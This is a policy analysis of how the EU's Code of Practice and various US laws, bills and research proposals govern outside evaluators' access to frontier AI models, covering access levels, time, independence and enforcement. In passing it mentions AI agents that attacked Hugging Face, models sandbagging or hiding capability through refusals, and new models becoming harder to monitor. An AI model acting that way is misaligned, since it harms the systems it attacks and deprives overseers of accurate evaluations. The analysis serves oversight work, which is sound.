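Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI work under contracts that the companies can decline to renew. A law or an agreed standard could make access less dependent on goodwill if it specifies clearly enough what developers must provide. The most detailed attempt is the European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which lists what developers of the most advanced models should give outside evaluators.

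The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is law. Signing it is not conclusive proof of compliance, and a company that doesn't sign has to show its compliance some other way. The rules on evaluators are in the chapter on safety and security, which the European Commission says concerns only the few providers whose models carry "systemic risk".

### When a developer needs an outside evaluator

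Before putting such a model on the market, a signatory must assess several risks, including help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control. It must run its own tests and also bring in qualified external evaluators. It can go without the evaluators only if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model, or if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. After a failed search, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

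The think tank interface had argued for external assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The exception for similar models goes beyond that proposal, and developers could stretch it. To use it, a developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no change that would materially raise the risk. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must also be no more than negligibly higher than the reference model's. But an exempt model can become a reference model once the developer has completed the rest of its assessment. Suppose a developer treats one percentage point, an invented figure, as negligible. After ten releases, its model could score ten points above the last one that outsiders tested. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could object to such a chain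 because the developer has to justify each comparison to it.

A search may also fail because of the developer's terms rather than a shortage of evaluators. The few specialised evaluators may turn down a company that offers a week of access and demands a veto over publication. The Code describes how to search but does not specify what terms the call must offer, so the AI Office would have to read the offer to judge whether a search was genuine.

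Developers must use outside evaluators only for the full assessment, which they must complete before release at the latest. Before then, lighter tests by the developer are enough. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on an internal research model, a kind of model that a developer could use for months before this duty applied.

The Code calls an evaluator independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. It doesn't specify how large a fee creates dependence. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, which it presented to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the experts suggested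 clarifying the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office published its current views in October, but they may change. Once it settles them, a developer will find it harder to count a business partner as an independent evaluator.

### What "appropriate" access, information and time mean

The Code says evaluators should receive adequate resources of four kinds:

- **Access to the model.** Where appropriate, this includes its chain of thought, its internal signals and the version with the fewest safeguards.
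- **Information.** Where appropriate for the risk and the test method, this includes the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results.
- **Time.** Evaluators need long enough to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example that suits most risks and methods.
- **Computing power, staff and engineering support.** The support should help evaluators find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

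Most of these duties depend on the word "appropriate". The Code's glossary defines it as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It defines best practice as whatever developers of these models accept as best. This is partly circular, because if every developer gave evaluators very little, a company could argue that doing so was best practice. That argument is harder to make because the Code's preamble says appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art.

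The Code gives the figure of 20 days only as an example. Anthropic has signed the Code, and METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. This doesn't prove a breach, because the figure isn't a firm minimum and Anthropic may have relied on other evaluators to comply, but it shows how hard it would be for an outsider to tell whether a signatory is keeping its promise.

The rules on evaluators' privacy are stricter. Before release, a developer may not store or analyse what evaluators send to the model, or the model's answers, without the evaluators' express permission. This would help protect a test like FrontierMath, though evaluators who use a company's API still can't check whether the company complies.

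After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. They must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing private data, and they normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. These terms give evaluators a clearer right to publish than most pre-release testers have.

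The AI Office also receives a report on each model, which must describe the access and resources that external evaluators had and state whether their findings influenced the decision to release the model. The evaluators can send the description themselves instead. Regulators can therefore learn terms that used to stay in confidential contracts, but developers don't have to include them in the summary they publish.

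### Three access levels, applied to one evaluation

Charnock and colleagues defined three levels, AL1 to AL3, to make the word "appropriate" more specific. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries, chain of thought, versions without safeguards, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, word probabilities, the filters' responses | Full view of the internals, custom training methods, direct access to the filters |
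| Training data | Topics included and excluded | Nothing more | Detailed contents and how staff selected them |
| Set-up | System prompt, tools and permissions | Sampling settings and tool configurations | Design of the agent's harness |
| Internal results | Statements about them | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List, design and performance | Nothing more | Exact thresholds and training data |
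| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for still larger jumps when the release depends on the evaluation. They match each level to a standard in the Code's glossary, an interpretation they acknowledge others may disagree with. They also say meeting best practice or the state of the art may not be enough to comply.

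The match is weakest at the lowest level, AL1. It is supposed to represent accepted practice, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of two Claude models in 2025 had only a week. The time AL1 gives evaluators therefore reflects what the Code calls for rather than what developers were doing.

AISI's 2025 tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards do not fit a single level. AISI had a helpful-only model and the option to switch safeguards off, which both belong to AL1. It could also read the monitor's reasoning, which is closest to the filter responses in AL2, but OpenAI's account does not mention the fine-tuning or word probabilities that AL2 also includes. The internal policy documents and unreleased prototypes go beyond AL1, and the work lasted months, which is long enough for AL3.

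A single label would hide most of this. Calling AISI's access "AL1" would leave out what it knew about the safeguards, and calling it "AL2" would imply that it could fine-tune the model. Reporting a level for each row would be more accurate, and Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer may offer different levels on different dimensions.

The levels also don't account for AISI's regular meetings with OpenAI or the target the two had agreed on, so an evaluator with the same access but neither of these would get the same score.

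### Who has signed, and what the Commission has done

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers evaluators. Meta has not signed, but the AI Act still applies to it.

The Commission could not enforce the Act's rules on these models for the first year. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the Commission still depended on offers from the companies. OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access.

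The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. The earlier date fits better with Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which had reported the requests by August 26.

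One set of requests asked about safety and security, including independent external evaluations. A developer that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, demand corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model in the EU. Much of this requires somewhere to run tests, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments.

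*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It also describes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers argue that the strictest duties still rest on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to check them. Their argument also applies to the rules on evaluators, because the Commission can now punish a false statement about access but must first discover that it is false.

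### Standards that evaluators and researchers have proposed

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency that an outside evaluation should meet. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted in Charnock et al.). It also recommends that evaluators receive, where relevant, the system prompt, facts about training, internal results and known weaknesses, and that they be able to fine-tune a model if its users can.

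This test is more flexible than a fixed access level. An evaluator who measures how often a chatbot gives false medical advice may need only queries, while one who looks for sandbagging may need the model's internals. But the developer and evaluator can disagree about what is sufficient, and a developer that wants to offer less has the stronger position. An evaluator can refuse to work with less than the minimum, but refusing is effective only if other evaluators do the same.

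The industry's own position gives companies more discretion. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes how its member firms carry out outside assessments "where appropriate", but treats them as an option rather than the default.

Brundage and colleagues classify audits by how much confidence a reader can place in the conclusions, using AI Assurance Levels from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they must take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, including models that only employees use. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

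Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline. They propose AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. An evaluation can rank high on access but low on assurance, so readers need to know both what the evaluator could see and how much of it the evaluator could check. For example, an evaluator with a model's complete weights would have AL3 model access, but its conclusions about training would deserve little assurance if they relied entirely on the company's unverified answers.

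### American agreements, state laws and bills

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's rules on evaluators. The White House agreement of September 2026 does not define outside reviews, so a company could satisfy it with almost any arrangement.

State laws are more definite. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. It doesn't itself require developers to hire an evaluator, nor does it specify what an evaluator should receive. Illinois will go further in 2028, when its requirement for yearly outside audits takes effect.

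Congress is considering stronger measures, but none is law. Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a developer could still face audits in Illinois.

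### Who chooses the tests, and whom evaluators can talk to

Most of these texts deal with access and documents in much more detail than with instructions and conversations.

| Text | Force in December 2026 | Who chooses the tests | Contact with staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Voluntary, but linked to a binding law | Not settled | Engineering support, but no right to interviews |
| AL1 to AL3 | Research proposal | Not covered | Not covered |
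| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard | Covered indirectly, through independence | Not among the recommendations above |
| AI Assurance Levels | Research proposal | Auditors set their own measures and criteria | Interviews, depending on the audit |
| White House agreement | Signed, but leaves reviews undefined | Not specified | Not specified |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Not covered | Not covered |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft with no legal force | Government evaluators would have a role | Evaluators would work inside companies |

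The Code protects evaluators' freedom to reach their own conclusions, but covers their freedom to choose questions in much less detail. A developer could give an evaluator 20 days and full documents but ask them to test only one filter. The Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour in evaluations, which would count against such a narrow request if the developer had no other tests. It also suggests blinding human graders to reduce bias, as medical researchers do, but doesn't specify when an evaluator should work without a briefing.

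The lack of a right to interview staff matters because staff can reveal errors in a document. When METR asked Anthropic for details of its first answer about the chain of thought, Anthropic investigated and corrected the answer. The Code would entitle evaluators to help with a broken test, but may not entitle them to that kind of follow-up. The AI Office, by contrast, can interview people when it inspects AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, according to Mondaq. The European Commission's *Call for participants* seeks expert advice on embedded evaluations, so later guidance may deal more directly with contact between evaluators and staff.

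### Trade secrets and security

Developers have reasons to limit what evaluators see. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators could use a model's word probabilities to work out parts of its architecture, and that a dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Supervising evaluators also takes time from staff who may already be busy with a release.

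Other industries reduce these risks with measures such as accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person needs, reading rooms on the company's premises and records of who opened which file. The Code requires evaluators to have adequate security and protect confidential information, and provides for background checks on people who might gain access to unreleased model weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of an audit team, or having an AI summarise it for the rest.

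These measures protect files better than they protect ideas. An API can keep the weights on the developer's servers, but an evaluator who learns about a clever training method will still remember it. An AI summary may leave out an important detail, and auditors would have little reason to trust a summary written by the developer's own model.

Security can also conflict with the evaluator's privacy. A company that wants to catch misuse of an unsafeguarded model would normally read the requests, but the Code forbids this before release without the evaluator's permission. Reading them might not show whether the model was misused anyway, because a test of hacking ability can look just like an attempt to hack. As a compromise, an outside custodian could hold sealed logs and open them only if there is evidence of misuse. The developer could then investigate a serious suspicion without seeing the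 questions in an ordinary test.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers can feasibly provide AL2. That seems right for most of the model access it involves, since companies have previously offered both fine-tuning and word probabilities. The case for AL3 is weaker because the privacy tools that might make it safe are still slow on large models, and in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tested a closed model with white-box access.

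Architecture is the hardest information for developers to share, and Anthropic withholds it even from the METR team in its offices. But the Code requires signatories to give the AI Office a general description of each model's architecture and, on request, a detailed one. The AI Office must legally protect this information, so it could read the design and tell evaluators whether a change had made the model's reasoning harder to monitor, without saying what the change was.
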